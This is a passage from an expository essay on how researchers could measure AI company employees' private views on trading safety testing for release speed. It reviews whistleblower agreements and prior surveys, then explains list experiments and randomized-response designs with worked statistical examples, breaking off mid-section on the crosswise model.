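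In May 2024, it became public that OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy. According to AIWI, which cites a post on the forum LessWrong, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life. Former employees would otherwise be among the best people to survey, since they know the company and no longer have a job there to lose, but under these terms they could lose much of their savings for criticizing it.

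In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of whom had worked at OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For instance, a company may not break any law by cutting a model's testing from six weeks to one.

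The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

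Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Some of the rules have changed since then. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, but AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found in mid-2025 that the other five companies it tracked had not published theirs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies about their policies in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered that employees could use the whistleblowing system to report pressure to compromise safety standards, while xAI listed only violations of laws and regulations. OpenAI also said it now used non-disparagement clauses only where it and an employee had each agreed not to criticise the other. The Information reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since updated their policies. It also reports that the EU's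 AI Act and California's SB 53 require protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, although the companies had lobbied against such laws.

These changes help people who report a danger to their company or a regulator, but do much less for people who answer surveys. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures. Researchers can ask employees for opinions more safely than for the facts behind them. An engineer can probably tell a survey team that she thinks testing is too short, but she may breach her contract if she adds that her team found a dangerous capability and had four days to examine it.

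Employees also have to know about a protection and trust it before it can affect their answers. In a survey that AIWI was running when Koch gave his interview, 55 percent of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. One employee told AIWI that using the official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A law against firing whistleblowers does little for an employee who expects that kind of retaliation, such as being left out of the next interesting project. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points to another reason for distrust, which is that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

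### How often employees keep quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of AI workers by Movchan, a marketing agency. In the survey, 82 percent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent named fear of losing equity.

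The question covered any concern about "safety, capability, or accuracy". An engineer who once failed to mention that a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy would count among the 82 percent, even if he always spoke up about safety. The share who had kept quiet about safety in particular is therefore at most 82 percent.

The 82 percent figure is also not unusual for office work, so it doesn't show that silence is worse in AI companies than elsewhere. *“Prestige Tax”*, a forum post on AI safety teams, cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin in which 85 percent of employees had withheld important information from their supervisors. Other questions give much lower figures. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans for *Trust @Work* (2026), a report on workplace ethics by the law firm Outten & Golden, one-third said that fear of the consequences would prevent them from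 reporting problems at work. Most people can remember holding back in a meeting, but far fewer would keep quiet about serious misconduct.

Whether Movchan's survey describes frontier AI companies at all depends on how many people answered, how Movchan recruited them and whom it counted as an AI worker. Someone who sets up customer service chatbots for small businesses might qualify. Recruitment could matter even more. If only 40 percent of AI workers had ever kept quiet, but they were seven times as likely as the others to respond to an invitation about silence at work, the survey would still produce a figure of 82 percent. As a marketing agency, Movchan also benefits from a number that journalists will repeat. Unless it discloses its sample and recruitment methods, the survey is evidence only that some people who call themselves AI workers say they have kept quiet.

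AIWI's earlier survey at least targeted the right people. Koch's team sent a separate link for each frontier company through its own network and later added a public call. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

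The first of these results suggests that some employees stay silent for reasons that have little to do with fear. An employee who cannot tell whether a test result is alarming may say nothing because she doesn't want to cause a panic over a minor fault. Better anonymity would not change her mind, but consulting someone with technical expertise might.

The unanimous result is a reason for caution. If 80 percent of all employees distrusted the government in this way, ten randomly chosen respondents would all do so about 11 percent of the time, but a hundred would almost never all do so. Complete agreement suggests that the sample was small, that it was like-minded, or that nearly everyone in these companies shares the opinion. A like-minded sample is plausible because people who worry about retaliation are probably overrepresented in AIWI's network.

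### What employees say about slowing down

For a March 2024 report on the security risks of advanced AI, commissioned by the US State Department, Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), one employee attributed a "lax approach to safety" at an unnamed company to its desire not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought the company lacked adequate measures to contain an AGI, although it expected to build one soon.

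Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. An employee may therefore keep quiet to preserve that influence rather than out of fear. Such an employee may care about safety more than a colleague who speaks out and leaves, but an outside observer would see only that they kept quiet.

The interviews cannot show how common such views were. Harris described Gladstone as a clearing house for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so contented employees had less reason to talk to it. AIWI has since published summaries of 16 anonymous cases at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, from March 2025 to February 2026, which have the same limitation. Both collections show that some employees were worried, and the Gladstone interviews also include one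 employee's view of the cause.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 in which 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 safety practices on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Of the respondents, 25 worked for companies building advanced AI. These employees, whose companies would have to follow the practices, appeared to support them most. Their ratings averaged 1.54 over all the practices, compared with 1.36 for people in nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for academics.

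The pattern changed for some of the practices that would delay companies or restrict what they can do. Average support for pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities was 1.4 among company employees and 1.9 among everyone else. Average support for notifying a government body before releasing a powerful model was 0.5 among company employees and 1.5 among academics. But company employees were more supportive than the others (0.9 against 0.4) of not releasing models far more capable than any existing one, which could also delay a product. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are at most a hint that company staff favor safety practices in general more than they favor stopping development.

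Even the higher overall average is less certain than it looks. Schuett and colleagues treated each rating as a separate observation, so an employee who agreed with everything counted dozens of times. The team also chose its experts by hand, mostly for their record in AI safety and governance, so its 25 company respondents may have had little in common with the engineers who build the models. The team suspected that the abstract wording of the practices had raised agreement. For example, a statement that companies should pause when they find dangerous capabilities doesn't specify who decides what is dangerous or how long the pause lasts.

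In the Movchan survey, 72 percent of respondents said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities, about twice the 35 percent of researchers who preferred slower progress three years earlier, in 2023. Opinion may well have shifted, but the surveys also used different questions and different kinds of respondents, and the uncertainty about Movchan's sample applies here too. The 72 percent may also mix support for a unilateral pause with support for a coordinated one.

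### Executives who buy AI and executives who build it

Polls of executives about AI mostly reach people whose companies use it rather than develop it. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, for example, describes a 2026 survey of 2,400 executives and employees about AI tools in ordinary workplaces. Ninety percent of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, which may be too optimistic. More than a third of the employees admitted to uploading confidential company information to public AI tools. The chief executives of six frontier companies would make up only 0.25% of a sample this size, too few to noticeably affect the results.

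Averages over executives in general are weak evidence of what the few people who run AI developers would accept. A retailer's chief executive may be well informed about AI risk, but she does not set the release date of a frontier model. In a slowdown, she would give up some convenience and perhaps her software lead over competitors, while the head of an AI company would give up revenue and possibly the lead in AI development.

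Questionnaires sent to AI developers have a different weakness. The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers under each company's name, where customers, regulators and journalists can read them, so they meet all the conditions that Blair and colleagues set for misreporting. The answers are useful as commitments that outsiders can later check, but they are poor evidence of what an executive privately wants. In July 2025 the institute listed answers on whistleblowing from only three companies: Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI. In November it listed five, adding Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, again declined to answer those questions.

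### Anonymity against verification

Company employees need more protection than academics, but stronger protection makes it harder to verify that they are employees. Asking people to answer from a work email address would verify their employment, but it would also show their employer that they had taken part and give the researchers a name to attach to each answer. Labenz told Koch that people don't necessarily want to confirm with a work address that they are taking a survey about whistleblowing.

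AIWI tries to get around this in a newer survey, developed with Coventry University and open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI recommends using a personal device and a private network, says it records no IP addresses and uses no cookies, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI also promises not to rank companies, which should reassure people who would soften their answers to avoid embarrassing their employer.

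AIWI uses four checks to screen out people who don't work at these companies. It distributes the survey through channels that give a first indication of who is responding, and it asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire and, after collecting the answers, removes those that contradict one another.

Some of these checks reduce anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Both statements may be true if the first refers only to data that could identify a person. But AI engineers know how much a record of times and clicks can reveal, so some may doubt the promise of anonymity. The insider questions also reduce anonymity. A question that fewer people can answer is better at excluding impostors, but a correct answer to it reveals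 more about where the respondent works.

A few ordinary background questions can also identify people. If a company has 2,000 technical employees in 20 teams, with four levels of seniority, a survey that asks for team, seniority and sex divides them into 160 possible groups, with an average of about 12 people in each. Asking which of three offices they work in reduces that to about four. A manager who read the raw data could probably guess who had written a complaint.

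Weak checks on whether respondents are employees can also distort survey results. Suppose 150 employees and 50 outsiders complete a survey, half of the employees support a pause, and all of the outsiders are campaigners who support it. Measured support is 62.5 percent instead of 50 percent. If questions testing insider knowledge screen out 45 of the outsiders and no employees, it falls to about 52 percent.

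Outsiders who get into a survey could also be AI chatbots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that chatbots could get into online surveys undetected. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a later study, which involved the survey company Prolific, concluded that the fear was exaggerated. That study tested ways of catching chatbots, with 25 attempts each by ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody could verify its claims. Even a few dozen undetected chatbots would matter in a survey of a few thousand people.

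Anonymity is less of a problem for whistleblowing than for surveys. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that whistleblower programmes work better if they accept anonymous reports. A regulator can check an anonymous report against documents, but a survey researcher has no way to check an anonymous respondent's claim that he would accept a three-month delay. The value of that answer therefore depends on the evidence that he works where he claims to.

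Schuett and colleagues partly combined the two. They emailed invitations to people they had already identified, and collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires. They also did not publish respondents' demographic data or written comments. This works if respondents trust the researchers not to link names to opinions, and 33 of the 51 were willing to be named publicly as participants. But it requires a list of people to invite, which researchers have for well-known safety specialists and not for ordinary engineers.

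AIWI has promised a report on its survey with Coventry University but does not appear to have published any results. The questions cover awareness of problems, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where employees can take them. The answers could show how freely employees talk about risk, but not how many weeks of delay they would accept to reduce it. To measure that, researchers could verify respondents' identities but keep each person's answers hidden, even from the researchers.

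## List experiments

A list experiment lets researchers verify who their respondents are without learning what any of them thinks about a sensitive subject. Respondents read several statements and report only how many are true of them. A random half see one extra, sensitive statement, and the researchers estimate what share of respondents it applies to by comparing the two groups' average counts. No published list experiment appears to have asked AI practitioners about safety and speed. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses the method with language models as respondents.

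### The method and a specimen list

Statisticians proposed a variant of the technique in 1979, and J. D. Miller described the technique itself in 1984, in a dissertation on surveying deviant behaviour. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, trace the technique's first use in political science to a 1991 survey of racial attitudes in the United States. Interviewers read one group of respondents a list of three things (a higher tax on gasoline, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and pollution by large corporations) and asked how many upset them. A second group heard the same list plus "a black family moving next door to you". Among white respondents, the first group averaged 2.13 and the second 2.20, which suggests that the idea of a black neighbour upset about 7 percent of them.

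The average did not show the large differences between regions. *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens, 1997) used a list experiment and found that prejudice in the South was still high, challenging the finding of many earlier surveys that white southerners' racial attitudes now resembled those of the rest of the country.

A list for AI practitioners could look like this:

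1. I would accept a lower salary to work from home every day.
2. I would accept a longer commute to join a smaller team.
3. I would rather give a talk than write a report.
4. I would rather start work before eight than finish after seven.
5. I would accept a shorter safety test to release before a rival.

The control group sees only the four harmless statements, and the treatment group sees all five, in random order. If a respondent in the treatment group answers "three", neither her employer nor the researchers can tell whether she counted the statement about safety tests. The harmless statements are also about preferences and sacrifices at work, so that the sensitive one is less conspicuous. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) describes a similar precaution of including some political statements in the lists so that respondents would pay less attention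 to the key ones.

### A worked example

Because chance decides who sees which list, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both groups' average counts. Each person in the treatment group who would accept the shorter test adds exactly one more. The estimated share of such people is therefore the treatment group's mean count minus the control group's:

estimated share = *m*₁ − *m*₀

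standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀)

Here *m* is a group's mean count, *s* is the standard deviation of its counts, and *n* is its size. 1 denotes the treatment group and 0 denotes the control group.

Suppose 500 practitioners see each list. The treatment group averages 2.45 statements with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the control group 2.10 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The estimate is 2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, so about 35 percent would accept a shorter safety test to beat a rival. The standard error is √(1.21/500 + 1/500), or about 6.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 22 to 48 percent.

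The interval is wide because most of the variation in the counts comes from the items about commutes, talks and early mornings. If all 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 1.5 points. A list experiment on the sixty or so executives who might control release dates at six frontier AI companies, with thirty in each group, would have a standard error of 27 points, so the method is useless for surveying them separately.

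Suppose that another 500 practitioners answer a direct question about the same statement, and 15 percent say it is true of them. The list experiment's estimate of 35 percent is 20 points higher, with a 95 percent interval for the gap from about 7 to 33 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the list experiment worked and nobody falsely claimed to be willing, 20 of every 100 practitioners would accept the shorter test but deny it when asked directly, which is more than half of the 35 who would accept it.

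However, the gap measures net misreporting, so false claims of willingness would offset some of the false denials. The gap also depends on how private the direct question was. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* points out that people already have considerable privacy when they answer an online survey alone, so the gap would probably be larger in an interview.

Even a perfect estimate of 35 percent wouldn't show how much testing people would give up, since a "shorter" test could be a day or a month shorter. Researchers could measure this by adding treatment groups. The 1991 survey had two, which saw the same three harmless items but different sensitive ones, and compared both with a single control group. A survey of practitioners could show one group "I would accept a four-week safety test instead of a six-week one to release before a rival" and another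 group the same statement with one week instead of four. A third group could see the one-week version with no mention of a rival. If far fewer people accepted that version than the one with the rival, competition would account for much of the willingness to cut testing.

### What has to be true

The subtraction gives an unbiased estimate if the researchers assigned the lists at random, adding the sensitive statement does not change how many of the other statements people count, and people count the sensitive statement truthfully. Blair and Imai call the last two assumptions "no design effect" and "no liars". The estimate stays unbiased even if people answer the harmless statements untruthfully, as long as they do so to the same extent in both groups.

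Random assignment is easy to program, but practitioners can undo it by dropping out. Someone who reaches the statement about safety tests may suspect a trap and close the survey, while nobody in the control group has that reason to quit. Suppose 175 of the 500 people in the treatment group would accept the shorter test, and 50 of those 175 quit. The estimate would then be about 28 percent instead of 35. Sharing links could also undermine random assignment. If an engineer forwards the link to her version to her team, her colleagues will all see the same list.

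A design effect can arise when people judge the statements against one another. A longer commute may seem trivial next to a decision that could endanger strangers, so more people may say they would accept the commute. A design effect can also arise when a respondent annoyed by the sensitive statement gives a low number without much thought. If one person in ten left a harmless statement out of their count for this reason, the treatment group's mean would fall by 0.1 and the estimate would fall from 35 to 25 percent.

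The assumption of truthful counting is most at risk when the count itself reveals the answer. A respondent in the treatment group who answers "five" admits that she would accept the shorter test, so she may say "four" instead. This is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect can occur when the sensitive statement is the only one that applies. Answering "one" would not prove that the respondent counted that statement, but she may answer "zero" for fear that others will guess she did. A truthful "zero" also reveals that a respondent would refuse the shorter test, so someone whose manager is obsessed with release dates might answer "one" to hide this.

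In the worked example, suppose each harmless statement applies to 52.5 percent of people, independently of the others, which produces the control group's mean of 2.10 and standard deviation of 1.0. All four statements then apply to 7.6 percent of people, and none to 5.1 percent. If 35 percent of each group would accept the shorter test, and all of those who would accept it conceal this, these effects lower the estimate by 4.4 points, to just under 31 percent.

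Some people may also leave the sensitive statement out of their count even though nobody could identify them, for instance to protect their company's average if the researchers publish results by company. A list experiment cannot correct for self-deception either, because people count only the statements they believe are true of themselves.

### Better lists

Ceiling and floor effects are rarer when few people agree with all the harmless statements or with none of them, so researchers often include one statement that applies to nearly everyone and one that applies to almost nobody. Blair and Imai also suggest including negatively correlated statements, where people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, such as "I do my best work before breakfast" and "I do my best work after midnight."

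Suppose the researchers replace the four harmless statements with two unrelated pairs of this kind. Each statement still applies to 52.5 percent of people, but the two statements in each pair have a correlation of −0.5. The share of people to whom all four apply falls from 7.6 to 2.3 percent. The counts also vary less, which reduces the standard error from 6.6 to 5.0 points without adding respondents.

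Exact opposites would ruin the survey, though, by revealing whether each respondent had counted the sensitive statement, and AI engineers would probably notice. Everyone would count exactly one statement from each of the two pairs, so a total of three would mean the respondent had counted the sensitive statement, and a total of two would mean she had not.

A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same number of respondents. The researchers write two lists of harmless statements, A and B, and everyone answers both. Half the sample sees the sensitive statement on list A and the other half sees it on list B, so each person is in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other. The researchers calculate an estimate from each list and average the two. With 1,000 practitioners and two lists like the one in the worked example, the standard error would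 fall from 6.6 to about 4.7 points if people's counts on the two lists were unrelated. A large disagreement between the two estimates would also suggest a problem with at least one list.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this design in July 2026 to ask workers on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. Each list had one common, one moderately common and one rare harmless statement, chosen after two pilots. Respondents had to get a practice count right before they could start.

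The double list gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, compared with 11.3 percent when the team asked other workers directly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The list estimate had a confidence interval about 1.6 times as wide, even though it came from 1,996 people and the direct estimate from 504. Both figures may be far too low, because when the team examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly, they found that 68 percent had used it on a study. A list keeps individual answers secret, but that would not have helped if people had simply forgotten a single use.

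### Checking and modelling the counts

Some design effects are visible in the data. In the 1991 survey, 1.4 percent of the control group said that none of the three items upset them, while 3.0 percent of the group whose list also included a black family moving in said that none of the four did. If everyone answers truthfully, adding an item cannot increase the share of people who count zero. Hiding only the answer to the sensitive item cannot increase it either, because people who do that give the same count they would have given in the control group.

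The test that Blair and Imai devised generalises this reasoning. Whatever a person's count of harmless items, adding a sensitive item should leave their total unchanged or raise it by one. The researchers use the two groups' answers to estimate the share of each type of person, such as people to whom two harmless items and the sensitive one apply. A true share can't be negative, so if an estimate is negative, the test checks whether chance could plausibly explain it. For the black family item, the estimated share of people upset by that item and nothing else was −1.7 percent. The *p*-value was 0.022, just below the threshold of 0.025, so they rejected the assumption of no design effect. The 7 percent estimate for that item is therefore doubtful. A second sensitive item, about black leaders asking for affirmative action, passed with a *p*-value of 0.394.

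Passing the test is weak evidence that a list works. Some respondents may count too many harmless statements and others too few, so that the errors cancel. In Blair and Imai's simulations, the test also had little power when both the sensitive item and the harmless ones were moderately common, and larger samples did not help much. The specimen list is close to that situation, so a survey of practitioners would need pilots as well as the test.

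Researchers may also want to know who would accept a shorter test, for example whether managers are more willing than engineers. They could do the subtraction separately for each group, but with few people in each the results would be very imprecise. Blair and Imai instead recommend regression models that use the whole sample at once:

expected count = *f*(*x*) + *T* × *g*(*x*)

Here *x* stands for characteristics such as rank and age, and *T* is 1 for people who saw the sensitive statement and 0 for everyone else. The function *f* predicts how many harmless statements apply to someone with those characteristics, and *g* predicts the probability that the sensitive one does. Researchers can estimate both functions with nonlinear least squares, which fits them to the average counts, or with maximum likelihood, which uses the full distribution of counts and is more precise if its assumptions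 hold.

Using such a model on a 1994 survey, Blair and Imai estimated that white respondents without a college education were much more likely than graduates to conceal anger about affirmative action. But they acknowledged that graduates may have kept lying in the list experiment. A survey of practitioners would have the same ambiguity. If the gap between the list and the direct question were smaller for managers than for engineers, managers might be more candid when asked directly, or they might trust the list less.

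### Careless answers

*List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2017) examines errors made by people who misread instructions and rush. Suppose some respondents pick a number at random. Their answers average 2 in the control group, where they choose from 0 to 4, and 2.5 in the treatment group, where they choose from 0 to 5. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of them would accept the shorter test, although they never considered it. This difference is the same for a list of any length, although Ahlquist suggests that the bias disappears as lists grow longer.

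Random answers pull the estimate towards 50 percent, so they distort it most when the true share is far from 50 percent. If 10 percent of respondents answered at random and nobody would accept the shorter test, the estimate would be 5 percent. With the same rate of random answers and a true share of 35 percent, the estimate would be 36.5 percent.

People who always pick the highest number bias the estimate more, because each of them adds a full statement to the difference. Ahlquist describes a 2013 survey in which he and two colleagues used abduction by extraterrestrials as the extra item. About 2.4 percent of the people who saw it said that all five things on the list had happened to them that year: alien abduction, jury service, a tax audit, a cancelled flight and calls from telemarketers. Simple subtraction still gave an estimate near zero, but the maximum likelihood model gave a much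 larger one because it treats every "five" as truthful.

In simulations with 1,000 respondents, 3 percent of whom picked the maximum regardless of the truth, the maximum likelihood model overestimated a true share of about 12 percent by roughly 15 points. Simple subtraction was off by less than half as much. Ahlquist advises against the model when fewer than about 20 to 25 people give the highest count. In the worked example, only about 13 of the 500 people in the treatment group would truthfully answer "five", or about four with the negatively correlated statements. Designs that protect practitioners' privacy well therefore give the model little reliable data, so researchers should start with the subtraction.

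Carelessness probably does not explain the 20-point gap in the worked example. If the direct answer of 15 percent was accurate, about 57 percent of respondents would have to answer at random, or 24 percent would have to pick the maximum, to raise the list estimate to 35 percent. Both figures are far higher than the 2 to 3 percent who chose the highest number in the surveys Ahlquist describes. Carelessness could much more easily explain a 5-point gap.

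Researchers can make the two lists equally long by adding a placebo item to the control list. This is a statement that is almost certainly false for everyone, such as "I worked in Antarctica last month". People who answer at random then average 2.5 in both groups and add nothing to the difference between them. But they are still part of the sample, so the estimate is too low. If 10 percent answer at random, a true 35 percent becomes an estimate of 31.5 percent. A separate list with an item of known frequency can, like the alien question, help researchers judge how large the problem is.

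Respondents who are trying to answer correctly can also find counting difficult. Kramon and Weghorst (2019), in *(Mis)Measuring Sensitive Attitudes with the List Experiment*, gave Kenyan respondents harmless lists about food and daily activities, and asked about the same items directly. More than 40 percent gave inconsistent answers, and the errors were most common among people with less education or weaker numeracy. When the lists concerned political violence, the standard method produced a lower estimate of support for it than direct questions did. Results improved when respondents could tally the items privately, with or without cartoons to help them.

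AI practitioners should find the arithmetic easy, so their errors are more likely to come from haste than from confusion. Private tallying could still help if respondents do it on paper. Engineers may suspect that tick boxes in an online survey record their clicks.

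## Randomized response and the crosswise model

In a list experiment, half of the respondents never see the sensitive statement, and the other half's views on unrelated topics, such as commutes and early mornings, add noise to the estimate. Randomized response is less wasteful because everyone answers about the sensitive subject. A chance device that only the respondent can see hides what the answer means. The technique dates from 1965, but *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found "surprisingly few applications" of it half a century later.

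### Warner's spinner

Warner designed the technique in *Randomized Response* (1965) for face-to-face interviews. To use it with AI practitioners, the interviewer would hand the respondent a spinner that stops on A three times out of four and on B otherwise. A stands for "I would accept a shorter safety test to release before a rival", and B for "I would not accept a shorter safety test to release before a rival". The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says "yes" if the statement it points to is true of her and "no" if it is false, without revealing which statement it was. An engineer who would accept the shorter test therefore says "yes" on A and "no" on B, and an engineer who would refuse it does the reverse.

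Let *p* be the probability that the spinner stops on A, *t* the true share of people who would accept the shorter test, and *y* the share who say yes. The yes answers come from willing people who got A and unwilling people who got B:

*y* = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (2*p* − 1) × *t* + (1 − *p*). Solving for *t* gives the estimator:

*t* = (*y* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

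Suppose *p* is 0.75 and 400 of 1,000 practitioners say yes. The estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 30 percent. As a check, 300 willing people would produce about 225 yes answers and 700 unwilling people about 175, for a total of 400.

The standard error of the estimate is the standard error of the yes share, √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*), divided by 2*p* − 1. Here that is 1.55 points divided by 0.5, or 3.1 points. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and the simple list experiment with 1,000 people had a standard error of 6.6 points. For the sixty or so executives who might control release dates, the spinner would reduce the standard error from the list's 27 points to about 13, which is still too large for the estimate to be of much use.

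Warner thought the extra noise was worth accepting because direct answers can be biased. He compared the methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In this example, the spinner has a lower error than a direct question if more than about one in eleven willing practitioners would deny their willingness when asked openly. But the comparison assumes that everyone follows the spinner's instructions, which people often fail to do.

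### What one answer reveals

An employee who fears identification will want to know what her answer would tell a manager who got hold of the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who said yes would accept the shorter test:

*p* × *t* / *y* = 0.75 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.56

A manager who knew only the overall result would have put the chance at 30 percent. Seeing her "yes" should raise his estimate to 56 percent, whereas a "no" would have lowered it to 12.5 percent. She can still deny it, but he now has reason to think it more likely than not.

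Researchers can protect the respondent better by moving *p* closer to one half, but their estimate becomes less precise. The figures in the table are for 1,000 respondents and an assumed true share of 30 percent.

| *p* | Standard error | Chance that someone who said yes is willing | Chance that someone who said no is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 1.4 points | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 79% | 5% |
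| 0.75 | 3.1 points | 56% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 7.9 points | 39% | 22% |
| 0.5 | No estimate possible | 30% | 30% |

Whatever the manager believed beforehand, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a person is willing by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 3 when *p* is 0.75. Many AI engineers will recognise this as a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about one person. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes the version for a single answer as a bound on this kind of ratio. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) notes that Google's Chrome browser used a tool based on randomized response to detect security problems.

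But the limit applies to each answer separately. If a researcher asked an engineer the same question in five yearly surveys, with a new spin each time, five yes answers would multiply the odds that she is willing by 243, raising the probability from 30 to 99 percent.

How much protection people need depends on how much they dislike lying. In a model by Lars Ljungqvist, explained in a quantitative economics lecture from QuantEcon, respondents weigh that dislike against the suspicion a truthful answer would bring. Suppose an engineer who is willing to trade safety for speed answers truthfully unless saying yes instead of no would raise others' estimate of the chance that she is willing by more than 40 percentage points. When *p* is 0.75, a yes adds 44 points, so she lies. When *p* is 0.7, it adds 34 points and she tells the truth, while the standard error rises only from 3.1 to 3.9 points.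 Researchers cannot observe anyone's limit, so they would do better to choose a *p* that satisfies cautious people and recruit a larger sample to offset the larger standard error.

### Forced answers and unrelated questions

Both of Warner's statements are about the sensitive subject, which may put people off. In the forced-response variant there is only one statement, and chance sometimes dictates the answer. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics*, had respondents roll two dice. They had to say yes on a total of 2, 3 or 4, say no on 11 or 12, and answer honestly on anything else. The probabilities are 1/6, 1/12 and 3/4, so the share of yes answers is 1/6 + 0.75*t*, and the estimator is

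*t* = (*y* − 1/6) / 0.75

For a true share of 30 percent and 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 3.1 for Warner's spinner, even though respondents face the sensitive statement itself equally often. But they have less privacy, because a "yes" now means a 70 percent chance that the person is willing, up from 56 percent with the spinner. QuantEcon cites a proof by Leysieffer and Warner that the variance can fall only if at least one of the two answers becomes more revealing.

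Forced answers also bother people. If she rolls a three, an engineer who would never shorten a safety test has to say that she would. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that respondents worried that others would mistake innocent answers for admissions. In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy* (Bullek, Garboski and colleagues, 2017), 228 people used three spinners, which told them to answer truthfully 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time. When they could choose a spinner for a last, very sensitive question, more than three quarters picked the most private one. But the least private was more than twice as popular as the middle one, and several people who chose it said they did not like to lie.

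Some forced-response designs dictate only yes answers. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Coutts and Jann, 2008) describes one in which people toss a coin, answer truthfully on heads and say yes on tails. A "no" then proves that the person does not have the sensitive trait. This is harmless if the subject is shoplifting, since nobody minds being known as honest. QuantEcon cites the statistician Jan Lanke's argument that people want to hide only membership of the sensitive group. That does not hold for AI companies, where an employee may fear looking reckless or looking like an obstacle to the next release. A survey of practitioners therefore needs a design that protects both answers.

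The unrelated-question variant avoids dictated answers by giving people a harmless question instead. De Schrijver's example is whether the respondent was born in August, which is true of about 8.5 percent of people. If the dice send three quarters of respondents to the sensitive question and the rest to the harmless one, the estimator is

*t* = (*y* − 0.25 × 0.085) / 0.75

Everyone can now answer a real question truthfully, but August is a poor choice because so few people were born then. Nearly all the yes answers come from the sensitive question, so someone who says yes has a 94 percent chance of being willing. Asking whether the respondent was born in the first half of the year would reduce that chance to about 75 percent and increase the standard error only from 1.8 to 2.0 points.

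### The crosswise model

Yu, Tian and Tang (2008), in *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, did away with the spinner and the dice. In their crosswise model, respondents read a harmless and a sensitive statement together and report only whether their answers to the two match. A version for AI practitioners could look like this:

1. My mother was born in January, February or March.
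2. I would accept a shorter safety test to release before a rival.

Respondents choose between "both statements are true or neither is" and "exactly one statement is true".

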